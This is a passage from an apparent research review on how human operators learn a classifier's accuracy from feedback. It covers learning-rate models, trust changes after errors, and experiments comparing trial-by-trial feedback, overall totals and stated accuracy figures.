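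With *a* = 0.9 and *α* = 0.1, the variance is 0.1 × 0.09 / 1.9 = 0.0047, and the standard deviation is about 7 percentage points. The estimate is correct on average, but at any given moment it is likely to be several points too high or too low, and the typical error is as large after 1,000 cases as after 100.

A simple average over all cases does settle: with the same classifier, its standard deviation falls from 4.7 percentage points after 40 cases to 2.1 after 200. If an operator instead follows the delta rule with a learning rate of 0.1, the long-run estimate is no more precise than a simple average of 19 cases.

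When researchers ask for a single estimate at the end of practice, the result can depend on the order of the cases. If all the operators in a group follow the delta rule and see the same cases in the same order, they all give lower estimates when the classifier gets the last case wrong. If the order differs between operators, these fluctuations largely cancel in the group's mean, but many individual estimates are still far from the classifier's true accuracy.

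But the average reacts slowly when accuracy changes. In the group whose classifier was right on 95% of the first 40 cases and 55% of the next 40, an operator who starts with *p* = 9 and *q* = 1 and counts everything equally would estimate 94% after the first phase. After the second, the estimate would still be 77%, 22 points too high. An operator using the delta rule with a learning rate of 0.1 would by then estimate about 56% on average, although individual estimates would vary around this by about 11 points.

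The learning rate is therefore a compromise between reacting quickly and staying steady, as the table shows for a classifier with 90% accuracy.

| Learning rate | Fall in a 90% estimate after one error | Share of an initial mistake left after 40 cases | Long-run standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 2.7 points | 30% | 3.7 points |
| 0.1 | 9 points | 1.5% | 6.9 points |
| 0.35 | 31.5 points | less than 0.1% | 13.8 points |

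No row fits both main findings from the vessel experiments. The large effect of the latest answer suggests a high learning rate, but the lag and the lasting effect of a bad period suggest a low one, since at a rate of 0.1 almost none of a bad period's effect would remain after 40 good cases.

### Learning at two speeds

Learning at two speeds could explain both findings. In this version of the delta rule, the operator keeps a slow estimate and a fast one, and normally reports the slow one. If the two differ by more than a threshold, the classifier's accuracy may have changed, so the operator reports the fast estimate until the two are close again.

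Researchers fitted this model and several others to the estimates of 240 of the vessel participants. They excluded the other 20, who had left the slider at 50% more than half the time or had given long runs of 0%, 50% or 100%. In the group whose classifier began at 90% and then fell to 75%, the average fitted values were 0.03 for the slow learning rate, 0.35 for the fast one and 31 points for the threshold. The table applies these values to an operator whose two estimates start at 90%.

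| Classifier's answer | Slow estimate | Fast estimate | Difference | Operator reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | 90% | 90% | 0 points | 90% |
| Wrong | 87.3% | 58.5% | 28.8 points | 87.3% |
| Wrong | 84.7% | 38.0% | 46.7 points | 38.0% |
| Right | 85.1% | 59.7% | 25.4 points | 85.1% |

The first error barely changes the reported estimate, but the second lowers it by almost 50 points. One correct answer then restores most of the loss. These values may not match any participant's exactly, and people's actual answers were noisier than the model's. Fitting the model to those answers required random variation with an average standard deviation of between 10 and 21 points, depending on the group. A single answer is therefore a rough guide to what a person believes, even when we know how that person learns.

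The fitted values also suggest how long the lag lasts. In the group that began with 95% accuracy, the average starting estimate was 74% and the average slow learning rate was 0.03. An operator with these values would have a slow estimate of about 89% after 40 cases, 6 points too low. If accuracy then dropped to 55%, the slow estimate would still be about 65% after 40 more cases, 10 points too high. These are calculations from group averages, not observed errors, and they leave out the times when an operator would report the fast estimate instead.

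The rival models include the beta-binomial average and the delta rule with a single learning rate. In three others, based on memory, people do not keep a running estimate. In the first, they recall one past answer, most likely a recent one, and judge by that. In the second, they use either the latest answer or the average of all earlier ones. In the third, they recall earlier occasions when the same pattern had just occurred, such as a right answer followed by a wrong one, and base their judgment on what came next.

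In another model, people keep an estimate until the evidence against it is strong enough. They then decide that the classifier's accuracy has changed and form a new estimate from the cases since the change. They may later decide that it hadn't changed after all. Their estimates move in occasional steps, whereas under the delta rule estimates move a little after every case. The researchers also included a baseline in which people never learn.

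They compared the models with the Bayesian information criterion, a score that rewards a close fit to the data and penalizes extra parameters. The two-speed rule had the best total score in seven of the eight groups, even though it has more parameters than most of the other models. It came second in the remaining group, and would have come first without one participant who answered in an unusual way. The delta rule with one learning rate was second-best in five groups. It fitted reasonably well, but when its learning rate was low enough to match the gradual learning, it understated the effect of the latest answer.

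The beta-binomial average's poor fit is more informative than the two-speed rule's good fit. In seven groups the classifier's accuracy changed, so it made sense to give recent cases more weight. In the eighth, accuracy stayed at 75% for all 160 cases, and weighting every case equally, as the beta-binomial average does, would have been the better strategy. But the two-speed rule still fitted this group best, and the average fitted worse than a baseline with no learning. People therefore seem to give recent answers extra weight even when the classifier is stable, though nobody had told these participants that it was.

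An operator who practices with an unchanging classifier is in much the same position. If operators learn as these participants did, more practice will remove most of an initial mistake, but their estimates will still shift with the latest few answers. Giving recent cases some extra weight can still be useful. If an adversary tampers with a system that has worked well for years, an operator who averages its whole record will take far too long to notice.

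The result also depends partly on how researchers collect the estimates. In earlier work on how people judge probabilities, the slider stayed where the participant had last put it, so leaving an estimate unchanged took no effort. This may have made people seem to learn in steps. In the vessel experiments, participants had to move the slider from 50% every time, so they had less reason to repeat an old answer. People may also distort probabilities when they report them, for example by overstating small ones. When the researchers allowed for such distortion in the models where this was possible, the two-speed rule still fitted best, followed by the single-speed rule.

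### How much people differ

The best model for a group may not describe most of its members. For 83% of participants, one model was clearly better than all the others. The next table shows which models these were. The middle column covers the group whose classifier was right 75% of the time throughout, and the last column gives the lowest and highest figures across all eight groups.

| How the person seems to learn | Constant accuracy | Range over all groups |
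|---|---|---|
| Delta rule with two speeds | 26% | 17–48% |
| Delta rule with one speed | 9% | 5–22% |
| Recalls one past answer, usually a recent one | 26% | 0–26% |
| Uses the latest answer or the overall average | 17% | 0–17% |
| Changes the estimate in occasional steps | 4% | 4–37% |
| Averages all experience equally | 4% | 0–9% |
| Compares with earlier runs of the same pattern | 0% | 0–4% |
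| Does not learn | 13% | 4–47% |

Each group had only about 30 members, so 4% represents a single person and the exact percentages are not very reliable. Even so, people varied widely. In the group with constant accuracy, no model was the best for much more than a quarter of the clear cases. Most people in that group did give extra weight to recent answers. The models in the first four rows share this feature, and together they account for 78% of the group's clear cases.

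Equal averaging, the right method for a classifier that never changes, was rare everywhere. People who changed their estimates in steps reacted little to the latest answer but still learned from longer stretches of experience. In the experiment with repeated switches, they made up 37% of the clear cases in the group that started at 95%.

Some of the people who did not learn may not have tried. The largest share, 47%, was in the group whose classifier's accuracy dropped only from 90% to 70%, and only for 40 cases. The experimenters had told this group at the start that the classifier was 90% accurate, which was true for 120 of the 160 cases. Someone who believed them and ignored the feedback would have been right most of the time. An unchanging estimate is therefore weak evidence that a person cannot learn from feedback.

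All these participants had only one task and gave an estimate after every case, so they had the time and a reason to keep track of the classifier's record. Operators busy with several tasks may follow it less closely and rely more on what they already believe. Asking people for repeated estimates may itself make them pay more attention to the feedback, and practice outside the laboratory seldom includes such questions.

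### Trust after a single success or failure

Other researchers have tracked rated trust from one trial to the next and found that factors besides the classifier's accuracy can affect how people react to a single answer. Yang, Schemanske and Searle (2021), in *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, tested 75 adults on a memory task with an automated aid. Participants first looked at 150 pictures for two seconds each. After a distracting task, they saw 40 pairs of pictures and had to pick the one in each pair that they had seen before.

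In each trial, participants chose a picture and rated their confidence. They then saw which picture the aid recommended, made a final choice and learned whether that choice was right. Because there were only two pictures, they could also tell whether the aid had been right. Finally, they rated their trust in the aid on a scale that the researchers converted to 0–100. The aid was right on 70%, 80% or 90% of trials, depending on the group. Participants knew that the aid was imperfect but not how accurate it was. As in the vessel experiments, everyone received feedback.

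The table shows the average change in trust from one trial to the next. It leaves out two combinations that almost never occurred: a right final choice when the participant's first choice and the aid were both wrong, and a wrong final choice when both were right.

| First choice | Aid | Final choice | Change in trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | +1.2 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | +1.9 |
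| Wrong | Right | Wrong | +1.6 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | −3.7 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | −4.2 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | −5.0 |

Failures reduced trust more than successes raised it. Earlier researchers had found this with systems that failed only once or twice in a session, and Yang and colleagues found it even with an aid that failed on 12 of 40 trials. Trust that falls quickly and recovers slowly need not reflect a prejudice against machines, because an unprejudiced learner would show the same pattern. Under the delta rule, an error lowers an estimate *r* by *αr*, and a correct answer raises it by *α*(1 − *r*). If an operator correctly estimates that an aid is right 80% of the time, an error therefore lowers the estimate four times as much as a correct answer raises it.

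The ratio was smaller in the memory task. If one compares trials with the same first and final choices, failures changed trust about 2.6 times as much as successes when both choices were wrong, and about 3.1 times as much when both were right. The comparison is rough because trust points are not percentages of accuracy. The larger reaction to failures does not by itself show that people overreact to them. A useful classifier is right most of the time, so each rare error has to move the estimate more than each success does for the estimate to stay accurate.

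These small changes added up, and by the end the groups' trust was in the same order as the accuracy of their aids. After the last trial, trust averaged 57 for the aid that was right on 70% of trials, 74 for the 80% aid and 82 for the 90% aid.

The differences suggest that trust did not move in steps of constant size. Each ten-point rise in accuracy turns four failures into successes. If every failure lowered trust by about 4 points and every success raised it by about 1.5, each rise in accuracy would increase final trust by about 22 points. The actual differences were 17 and 8 points. Steps that shrink as trust nears the top of the scale, like those of the delta rule for correct answers, would produce this pattern. But the researchers found no significant effect of the aid's accuracy on step size, and trust varied widely within each group.

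The outcome of a trial also affected people's judgment of the aid. When the aid was wrong, trust fell by 3.7 points if the participant kept a correct first choice and by 5.0 if the participant switched from it to a wrong one, even though the aid had made the same kind of error in both cases. Yang and colleagues attribute the difference to outcome bias, the tendency to judge a decision by how things turned out. They found no significant effect of outcome when the aid was right, with trust rising by 1.9 points in one case and 1.6 in the other.

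Besides outcome bias, higher trust before the error could explain the result. Participants chose whether to follow the aid, and they were probably more willing to give up a correct choice when they trusted it more, so their trust could fall further. An experiment that randomly assigned good and bad outcomes while keeping the aid's error the same would separate the two explanations.

Changes in trust also depended on whether participants' own first choice had been right. A correct recommendation raised trust by 1.9 points when it led them to correct a wrong first choice, but by only 1.2 points when they had already been right. An incorrect recommendation lowered trust somewhat more when their first choice had been right than when it had been wrong, though this difference fell just short of significance (*p* = 0.07). Yang and colleagues call this a contrast effect and regard it as a bias. However,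 a question about trust lets people rate either the aid's accuracy or its usefulness. The effect would be a bias in rating accuracy, since a correct recommendation counts the same whether or not the operator was also right, but it makes sense in rating usefulness because an aid helps most when the operator is wrong.

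## Feedback after each trial compared with overall totals

Operators who are given an overall total don't have to estimate a percentage from a long run of successes and failures. But a total leaves out most of what happened during practice, and operators see a final total after they have formed an opinion of the classifier.

### What a total adds and what it leaves out

A total can be much more precise than an estimate formed from feedback after each trial. If a classifier is right 90% of the time, an operator who follows the delta rule with a learning rate of 0.1 will typically misjudge its accuracy by about 7 percentage points, however long practice lasts. A total is exact for the cases it covers and counts every error equally, whether the slide was easy or difficult, early or late. The hypothetical classifiers C and D, which made 20 errors each, would therefore have the same total, although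 operators who had watched D fail on easy slides would probably think less of it.

Counting every error once also hides changes in accuracy over time. In the vessel experiment with repeated switches, each group's classifier made 40 errors in 160 cases, so the final totals would have been identical. But in the last phase, the three classifiers were 55%, 75% and 95% accurate. Operators about to start real work would have needed to know their classifier's current accuracy.

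Accurate totals can still mislead operators about when to use a classifier. In the experiments in *Adapting to the algorithm* (Liang, Sloane and colleagues, 2022), participants knew that an algorithm was right 70% of the time. Its accuracy was the same on easier and harder cases. In one experiment, 55 students judged whether mammograms showed cancer, and in another, 32 judged whether a field of dots was drifting left or right. Participants were typically right on about 95% of the easier cases and 52% of the harder ones, which is barely better than guessing.

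If half the cases are easy, a person with these scores averages 73.5%. On totals alone, that person does better than the algorithm and should ignore it. But someone who ignored it on the easy cases and followed it on the hard ones would be right 82.5% of the time. Participants largely used this selective strategy. They could see how hard each case was and had feedback on their own performance, so they could work out when to follow the algorithm, which they could not have done from the 70% figure alone. Operators who cannot tell which cases suit the classifier cannot use this strategy. Liang and colleagues measured participants' use of the algorithm, not their estimates of its accuracy.

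### Timing and detail

Feedback after each trial comes earlier than a final total and contains more information. The table separates these two differences, using the soldier task as an example.

| | During practice | After practice |
|---|---|---|
| Case by case | "The classifier was wrong", after that trial | A list of all 200 slides, with the classifier's result on each |
| Count only | "6 errors so far", every 40 trials | "20 errors in 200" |

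Comparing two groups from the same row would test timing, and comparing two from the same column would test detail. Researchers more often compare the top left cell with the bottom right one. If those groups differ, either timing or detail could be responsible. Adding a group that gets both kinds of feedback does not separate the two effects, because that group has both trial-by-trial results and an exact count.

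Few experiments include the condition in the top right cell, in which operators see a list of the slides the classifier failed on without having met the errors one at a time. This condition would help explain any harm that visible errors do. A list should do less harm if the cause is operators' reaction in the moment, but just as much if the cause is their conclusion that a classifier that fails on easy slides must be poor in general.

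### What operators do with a final total

*Not all information is equal* (Du, Huang and Yang, 2019) describes one of the 2002 soldier experiments, which tested whether giving people an error total is better than giving them no total. Participants viewed 200 slides with either an automated or a human aid, and half of them then learned how many errors the aid had made. All participants rated the aid's performance, and those who had seen the total rated it more favorably, whether the aid was a machine or a person.

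This result would occur if operators underestimated the classifier's accuracy because they treated its disagreements with them as mistakes. A total shows them that many of those disagreements were not the classifier's mistakes. The improvement also occurred with human aids, so it does not depend on beliefs about machines.

The outcome was a rating, so it shows which way opinions moved but not how accurate they became. A numerical question about the same 200 slides would have been little use, because operators who had just read the total could repeat it. Asking how many errors they expected in the next 200 slides would test their beliefs better. The experiment compared a total with no feedback, so it does not show whether earlier or more detailed feedback would have worked better.

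Better ratings did not lead to better choices. Dzindolet and colleagues report that, of the participants who learned that their aid had far outperformed them, 81% still chose to be paid for their own answers. In a related experiment by Moes and coworkers, the aid made half as many errors as the participant over 200 trials, and 67% of students ignored it even after learning this. In both experiments, participants could choose almost entirely from the total, since the trials that would count came from the 200 they had just finished.

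Choosing badly cost students little. If a student made 60 errors in 200 slides and the aid made 30, the student would average 7 correct answers on ten randomly selected slides and the aid would average 8.5. At 50 cents per correct answer, declining the aid would cost the student about 75 cents in cafeteria coupons. Pride, or curiosity about one's own score, could easily be worth that much. The 81% and 67% figures are therefore good evidence that people will turn down a better classifier when little is at stake, but weaker evidence of what they would do when errors have serious consequences.

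Other participants learned that they and the aid had made about the same number of errors. When asked to justify relying on themselves, 71% of them wrote that they would not have earned more by relying on the aid. They had evidently compared the totals correctly. The students who turned down a much better aid may have understood their totals equally well and had some reason other than a false belief about accuracy.

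### After each trial, at the end, or both

Dzindolet, Beck and Pierce compared the two forms of feedback in the same task. The contrast detector again performed better than the operators, who answered each slide before seeing its answer. Operators learned of its superior performance after each trial, after all 200 trials, or both. In 2001, Dzindolet and colleagues described the outcome as a reduction in disuse and credited the experiment to a 2000 paper.

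Their summary gives one result for all the forms of feedback together, so it supports the claim that feedback helps but not that one form helps more than another. It is also consistent with the earlier 81%, because if nearly everyone chooses their own answers without feedback, showing them a total can lower that share and still leave it a majority. The outcome was again whether operators chose their own answers or the classifier's, so an operator who went from underestimating the classifier by 20 points to underestimating it by 5 would not count as improved if she still preferred her own answers. An operator who switched to the classifier for the wrong reasons would count as improved.

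Dzindolet and colleagues expected feedback to work mainly by lowering operators' opinions of themselves, which the researchers thought were too high. Both forms of feedback could do this. A final total gives operators one unwelcome figure, which they can put down to bad luck or a slow start. Feedback after each trial shows them dozens of times that they were wrong about a slide they have just seen. If repetition matters, trial-level feedback should have an advantage regardless of how precisely it conveys the classifier's accuracy.

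### When operators see the errors

Trial-level feedback also has a drawback, reported in *The role of trust in automation reliance* (Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues, 2003). In three studies, students did the soldier task with an automated aid. At first they considered the aid trustworthy and reliable, much as people had in the earlier predictions. After seeing it make errors, they distrusted it even when it was reliable.

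The second study independently varied whether operators received continuous feedback or only a later total, and whether they saw the aid's decisions. Operators matched their reliance to the aid's performance only when they received continuous feedback and did not see its decisions.

Operators normally need to see a classifier's answers to judge it. Here the feedback reported how the aid had done, so they could learn its record without seeing those answers. With only two categories, an operator who learns that he was right and the aid was wrong can even deduce the aid's answer. But he doesn't see "absent" appear on the screen just after he has spotted a soldier.

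A favorable record contains many such moments. Suppose again that the operator makes 60 errors in 200 slides, the classifier makes 30, and their errors are independent. The slides then divide as follows:

| | Classifier right | Classifier wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Operator right | 119 | 21 |
| Operator wrong | 51 | 9 |

On 72 slides, either the operator or the classifier was right and the other was wrong. The classifier would have saved the operator from an error on 51 of these slides and led him into one on 21. The overall totals, 60 errors for the operator and 30 for the classifier, reflect this difference correctly. But an operator who follows the session trial by trial may not weigh the two kinds of slide equally. If each of the 21 slides counts more than about 2.4 times as much as each of the 51, the classifier will seem worse than the operator.

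This tipping point hardly depends on the difficulty of the task. For an operator with error rate *e* and a classifier with half that rate, it is:

tipping point = *e*(1 − *e*/2) / [(*e*/2)(1 − *e*)] = (2 − *e*) / (1 − *e*)

The ratio is 2.25 when the operator errs on 20% of slides and 2.67 when he errs on 40%. In the memory task of Yang and colleagues, participants' trust changed about two to three times as much when the aid erred on a trial they had first got right as when it was correct on a trial they had first got wrong, which is close to these ratios. The comparison is loose because the study measured changes in trust, not weights in a choice, and because trust also rose slightly when both the participant and the aid were right. Still, an operator does not need an extreme bias for visible errors to cancel the advantage of a classifier that makes half as many errors as he does.

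Other explanations of the 2003 result are possible. Operators who never see a classifier's answers cannot count disagreements, so they have no misleading impression for the feedback to correct. Unless they work out its answers afterward, they also cannot notice that it failed on an easy slide and infer that it must be hopeless on hard ones. The study measured reliance, so it cannot show whether seeing the classifier's decisions lowered operators' estimates of its accuracy or only their willingness to use it. It also does not isolate the effect of timing, because operators with continuous feedback received more information and received it earlier.

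Liang and colleagues describe a 1986 experiment by Arkes and coworkers that found a similar effect of feedback without any machine. Participants used three grades on a report card to judge whether a student had made the honors roll. The experimenters gave them a rule: answer "honors" if there are two or more As, and "not honors" otherwise. Participants knew that the rule was right 70% of the time. Some also received a warning that most people cannot beat 70% and that those who try do a lot worse.

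Most participants departed from the rule anyway and scored lower than if they had followed it throughout. They departed from it more often when they received feedback during the task than when they did not. Everyone already had the same overall figure, so the difference shows the effect of adding case-by-case results, which made choices worse. Each of the rule's failures may have looked like an exception that a careful judge could have spotted. But someone who departs from a 70% accurate rule on a random 30% of cases will be right only 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3).

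The experiment measured only choices, so participants may have believed the 70% figure throughout and overrated their own chances. It still makes the 2003 finding easier to accept, because the rule was transparent and required no beliefs about automation. Feedback after each trial gives operators better evidence than overall totals do, but also more opportunities to misinterpret it.

### Explaining why the classifier errs

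If visible errors cause distrust because they seem inexplicable, explaining them might reduce that distrust. The third study in the 2003 paper tested this by telling some operators why the aid might err. For instance, a contrast detector can easily mistake a shadow for a person, and an operator who knows this need not conclude from one such mistake that the program is broken.

Dzindolet and colleagues found that the explanation raised trust and reliance for inferior aids as well as superior ones, so some of the added trust was unwarranted. An explanation of this kind contains no information about how often the classifier errs, so it cannot help operators tell a good classifier from a bad one. Because it makes each error less damaging to trust, it corrects operators who had judged a good classifier too harshly but misleads those who had rightly judged a classifier to be poor.

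A rise in trust alone does not show that operators have become better informed about a classifier's accuracy. Operators who took a total of its errors seriously would trust a poor classifier less and a good one more. To tell whether the total informed operators or only made them more favorable to the classifier, an experiment needs at least two classifiers of different accuracy, ideally one better and one worse than the operator, but many disclosure experiments use only one.

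### Stating the accuracy before use

Experimenters can also give operators an overall figure at the start. In an early version of the soldier task, operators received information about an aid's reliability early in the session. The aid was right on 60%, 75% or 90% of slides and gave its answer before the operator did. Operators' error rate was 27% on slides where the aid was wrong and 13% on slides where it was right. They were more likely to err by following the aid than by ignoring it at all three accuracy levels, so the early figure did not lead them to follow the 90% aid more selectively or more readily than the 60% one. Dzindolet and colleagues suggested that continual information, such as feedback after every trial, might have led operators to take the aid's reliability into account. The experiment did not vary when operators received the information, and it measured their behavior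 rather than their beliefs.

Another difficulty is that operators have to know how to use figures about particular kinds of error. Knocton, Hunter and colleagues (2021), in *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*, had 70 adults look for mines in sonar images with the help of a target recognition system. The system was 83% accurate in both settings, but one setting produced twice as many false alarms as the other. The table gives the results for the 100 images in each block, half of which contained a mine. The last two columns are calculated from the error counts.

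| Setting | Misses | False alarms | Right when it reports a mine | Right when it reports none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer false alarms | 11 | 6 | 87% | 80% |
| More false alarms | 5 | 12 | 79% | 88% |

Everyone used both settings, but only one group was told the false alarm rate before each block. Neither group received feedback on its decisions while using the system. The informed group trusted the system modestly more (*p* = 0.040). Uninformed participants were more inclined to report a mine when the system raised more false alarms, although mines were no more common. Informed participants responded similarly under both settings. The information did not significantly improve their detection of mines or increase their confidence.

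The rise in trust is hard to explain as a corrected belief about accuracy. Participants heard that the system would raise a false alarm on 24% or 12% "of the trials", but these were percentages of the images without a mine. As percentages of all trials, they were 12% and 6%. Anyone who took the 24% literally would have concluded that the system was right at most 76% of the time, which is too low, yet informed participants trusted it more. The script printed in the paper also wrongly describes the setting with more false alarms as detecting fewer mines, though this may be an error only in the printed version.

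Knocton and colleagues propose that people learn something about how a system works from information about an adjustable setting. If so, the disclosure may have acted partly like the explanations in the 2003 study, making errors seem normal without making their frequency clearer. They measured trust and confidence with questionnaires and recorded participants' answers to the images, but did not measure estimated accuracy. They compared giving information beforehand with giving none, so their results do not show whether timing matters.

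Du and colleagues varied what information participants received but not when they received it. Sixty people used a joystick to keep a drifting circle centered on one display, while an automated detector called out "Danger" if it found a person in any of four drone photographs on another. Each trial lasted ten seconds, and switching displays took half a second, so checking the photographs took time away from the joystick task. Participants learned the detector's overall accuracy, its predictive values or its hit and correct rejection rates. Predictive values are how often an alert, or the absence of one, is right. The hit rate is how often the detector raises an alert when there is a threat, and the correct rejection rate is how often it stays silent when there is none.

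People who knew the overall accuracy or the predictive values relied on the detector more appropriately and scored higher than those who knew the hit and correct rejection rates. Du and colleagues had expected those rates to be least useful because people cannot act on them directly. They illustrate this with an airport detector that recognizes 95% of threats and correctly passes 95% of harmless bags. If 1% of bags contain a threat, the chance that an alert is genuine is:

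0.95 × 0.01 / (0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.99) = 16%

Few security officers would do this calculation, and many would take 95% as the answer. A single overall figure is less detailed than a pair of hit and correct rejection rates, but operators can use it without further calculation. Adding detail to a total therefore helps only if operators can use the detail directly too. After a practice session that ends with "15 misses, 5 false alarms", the operator still has to work out how reliable each answer is, whereas "right 85 of the 90 times it answered 'present'" can guide the next decision. The experiment measured trust, reliance and task scores, so it does not show which of the three kinds of information would give people the most accurate beliefs.

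The accuracy operators are told may differ from the accuracy they experience. Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019), in *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, varied both a model's stated accuracy, measured on cases set aside when the model was built, and the accuracy people observed in practice. Both affected trust, and the effect of the stated figure could change depending on what people had observed. Operators' experience during practice can therefore strengthen or weaken the effect of a total announced beforehand.

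People have good reason to combine feedback from individual trials with overall totals. Suppose that developers report 90% accuracy on 1,000 test cases and an operator then sees the model succeed on 12 of 20. Pooling all the cases gives 912 out of 1,020, or 89%, so the operator's 20 cases barely change the estimate. But a model that was still 90% accurate would do this badly in only about one in 2,400 sets of 20 cases. A sensible operator would suspect that the new cases differ from the test cases and give the observed results much more weight than pooling does. Lower trust after such an experience would not be an overreaction to visible errors.

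Yin and colleagues measured trust by how often people changed their predictions to match the model's and how much they said they trusted it. Neither measure gives an estimate of accuracy in percent. Stated and observed accuracy also differ in more than timing, because stated accuracy summarizes cases that people never saw, while observed accuracy comes from cases they worked on themselves.

A later experiment, *When Confidence Meets Accuracy* (Rechkemmer and Yin, 2022), varied a model's stated accuracy, its observed accuracy and the confidence attached to its predictions. It measured people's belief in the model's accuracy separately from their agreement with it, how often they switched to its answer and their reported trust. The table shows the effects of confidence and stated accuracy in the analysis that left out observed accuracy. The figures are eta squared, roughly the share of the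 variation each factor explains.

| Outcome | Effect of the model's confidence | Effect of its stated accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in its accuracy | 0.111 | 0.016 |
| Agreement with it | 0.003 (not significant) | 0.007 |
| Switching to its answer | 0.005 (not significant) | 0.008 |
| Reported trust | 0.000 (not significant) | 0.035 |

The model's confidence explained about seven times as much of the variation in belief as its stated accuracy did, but it had no detectable effect on reported trust. Stated accuracy affected trust more than belief. Rechkemmer and Yin report that both effects on belief were highly significant, so stating an accuracy changes what people believe, though surprisingly little given that the figure is almost a direct answer to the question. People may have doubted that the figure applied to the cases in front of them, or taken a confident prediction as better evidence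 about those cases.

If the researchers had asked only about trust, they would have concluded that displayed confidence makes no difference. The mine-detection study and the soldier experiments that recorded only choices could also have missed changes in belief.

Some people may not know what a stated accuracy percentage implies. He, Buijsman and Gadiraju (2023), in *How Stated Accuracy of an AI System and Analogies to Explain Accuracy*, explained such figures by comparing them with something familiar. These analogies made the stated accuracy easier to understand, but did not necessarily improve people's reliance on the system or the performance of the person and system together.

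## Feedback about the classifier, the operator or both

An operator who knows exactly how accurate a classifier is can still make an appraisal error by misjudging his or her own accuracy.

### Two estimates and one choice

Suppose a classifier is right on 80% of slides and the operator knows this. She is right on 65% herself but believes the figure is 90%. Over 200 slides she expects 180 correct answers from herself and 160 from the classifier, so she uses her own answers. She gets 130 right, 30 fewer than if she had accepted the classifier's answer every time. More feedback on the classifier would not help, because her estimate of it is already correct. She would choose the classifier if her estimate of her own accuracy fell below 80%, even if it was still too high. Feedback that removes a little more than 10 of her 25 points of overconfidence is therefore enough.

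Suppose she is also wrong about the classifier, because she judges it by how often it agrees with her. If their errors are independent, she will estimate its accuracy at 59%. The table shows what she would choose after different kinds of feedback if she believes all of it.

| Feedback on | Her estimate of the classifier | Her estimate of herself | Answers she uses | Correct in 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
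| Neither | 59% | 90% | Her own | 130 |
| The classifier | 80% | 90% | Her own | 130 |
| Herself | 59% | 65% | Her own | 130 |
| Both | 80% | 65% | The classifier's | 160 |

Here neither kind of feedback improves her choice without the other, although each corrects a belief. With other numbers, one kind can be enough. If the classifier were right on 95% of slides, feedback on it alone would do, because even an operator who credited herself with 90% would prefer it. (All of this assumes that operators act on the comparison, which those who make intent errors do not.)

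Feedback about the classifier and feedback about the operator are hard to separate in practice. When there are only two categories, an operator who sees both answers can infer one kind of feedback from the other. A researcher who shows only one kind therefore can't control what operators infer from it.

### Giving the two kinds separately

Sarter and Lu (2019), in *Feedback on system or operator performance*, gave ten people feedback on an automated system's performance in a target identification task and another ten feedback on their own performance. The system's reliability changed during the task, and the size and duration of the change varied across four scenarios. People with feedback on the system adjusted their perception of its reliability sooner, especially when the change was large and long-lasting. Their trust ratings and performance did not differ from the other group's.

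The first result concerns a belief about the system and fits the simplest expectation, that people learn most about whatever the feedback describes. The other two results are weak evidence because the groups were small. With ten people in each group, an ordinary comparison of averages has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is about 1.3 standard deviations, which is very large for this kind of research. Sarter and Lu infer from the two null results that trust and performance are closely linked and matter more for reliance than perceived reliability does, but two outcomes that both fail to change in a small experiment need not be linked. The experiment also had no group without feedback, so it shows which kind of feedback worked better for perceived reliability but not how much either kind helped.

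*Does Feedback Increase Decision Aid Use Among Hiring Professionals?* (Thiele, Jackson and colleagues, 2020) describes a much larger experiment that varied feedback about the operator and feedback about the classifier independently. In it, 900 people with at least two years of hiring experience chose between two job candidates 20 times. They also predicted what percentage of employees each candidate would outperform. They could use a formula that weighted a cognitive test at 50%, a conscientiousness test at 40% and an unstructured interview at 10%. The screen already showed the weighted scores, so they only had to add them up. After each decision, some participants learned how many points off their own predictions were, some learned this about the formula's predictions, some learned both and some learned neither.

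People's choices did not match the formula's more often when they received either kind of feedback or both. Neither kind had an overall effect on how closely their predictions matched the formula's. People who received no feedback on their own predictions drifted slightly away from the formula over the 20 decisions, while those who received it did not, but Thiele and colleagues describe this effect as close to zero.

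With 900 participants, a small sample cannot explain this result. The feedback may have been unpersuasive. In the sample screen printed with the paper, the formula is off by 6.9 points on one candidate and 22.1 on the other, while the participant is off by 6 and 47. The formula did better overall, but it was slightly less accurate than the participant on one candidate and far off on the other. Errors of this size were common because the researchers generated each candidate's eventual performance by adding a lot of random variation to the formula's prediction. About a third of the candidates predicted to outperform half of all employees would end up outperforming fewer than 27% or more than 73% of them. Twenty decisions with outcomes this noisy may not convince anyone that a formula is better, even if it is the best predictor available. Participants also knew from the start which of the three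 scores predicted performance well, so some may have been approximating the formula in their heads.

The experiment can't show whether people's beliefs changed, because the researchers measured trust in the formula only before the first decision and never asked participants to estimate their own accuracy or the formula's.

### Feedback on decisions made with the classifier's help

Once operators can see a classifier's answers, the feedback "you were right" describes a decision that the classifier may have influenced, rather than the operators' own skill. In *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, Wiczorek and Meyer (2019) gave this kind of feedback to people whose classifier was better or worse than they were.

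Eighty students in Tel Aviv judged from the lengths of bars in a picture whether a product was faulty, as half of the products were. The classifier showed either a red "Sort out" or a green "Pass", and it was right 90% of the time for half of the students and 70% for the rest. The researchers had adjusted the difficulty so that people working alone would be more accurate than the 70% classifier but less accurate than the 90% one. Their average sensitivity was 1.79, which corresponds to an accuracy of about 81% for someone who favors neither answer.

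Everyone practiced with feedback after each trial, first alone for 60 trials and then with the classifier for 80. During the 200 main trials, feedback continued for half of each group and stopped for the other half. The experiment therefore compares continuing feedback after practice with stopping it, and has no group that practiced without feedback.

The table gives the results of those 200 trials. Confidence and trust are single ratings from 1 to 5. Compliance and reliance measure how far a red or a green signal shifts the point at which the operator calls a product faulty, so zero means the signal has no effect. The accuracies in the last column are calculated from the combined sensitivity of operator and classifier, again for someone who favors neither answer.

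| Classifier | Feedback continues | Confidence | Trust | Compliance | Reliance | Joint sensitivity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% accurate | Yes | 4.0 | 3.4 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 2.5 | 89% |
| 90% accurate | No | 3.2 | 3.3 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 2.0 | 84% |
| 70% accurate | Yes | 3.3 | 2.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.6 | 79% |
| 70% accurate | No | 3.0 | 2.4 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 1.6 | 79% |

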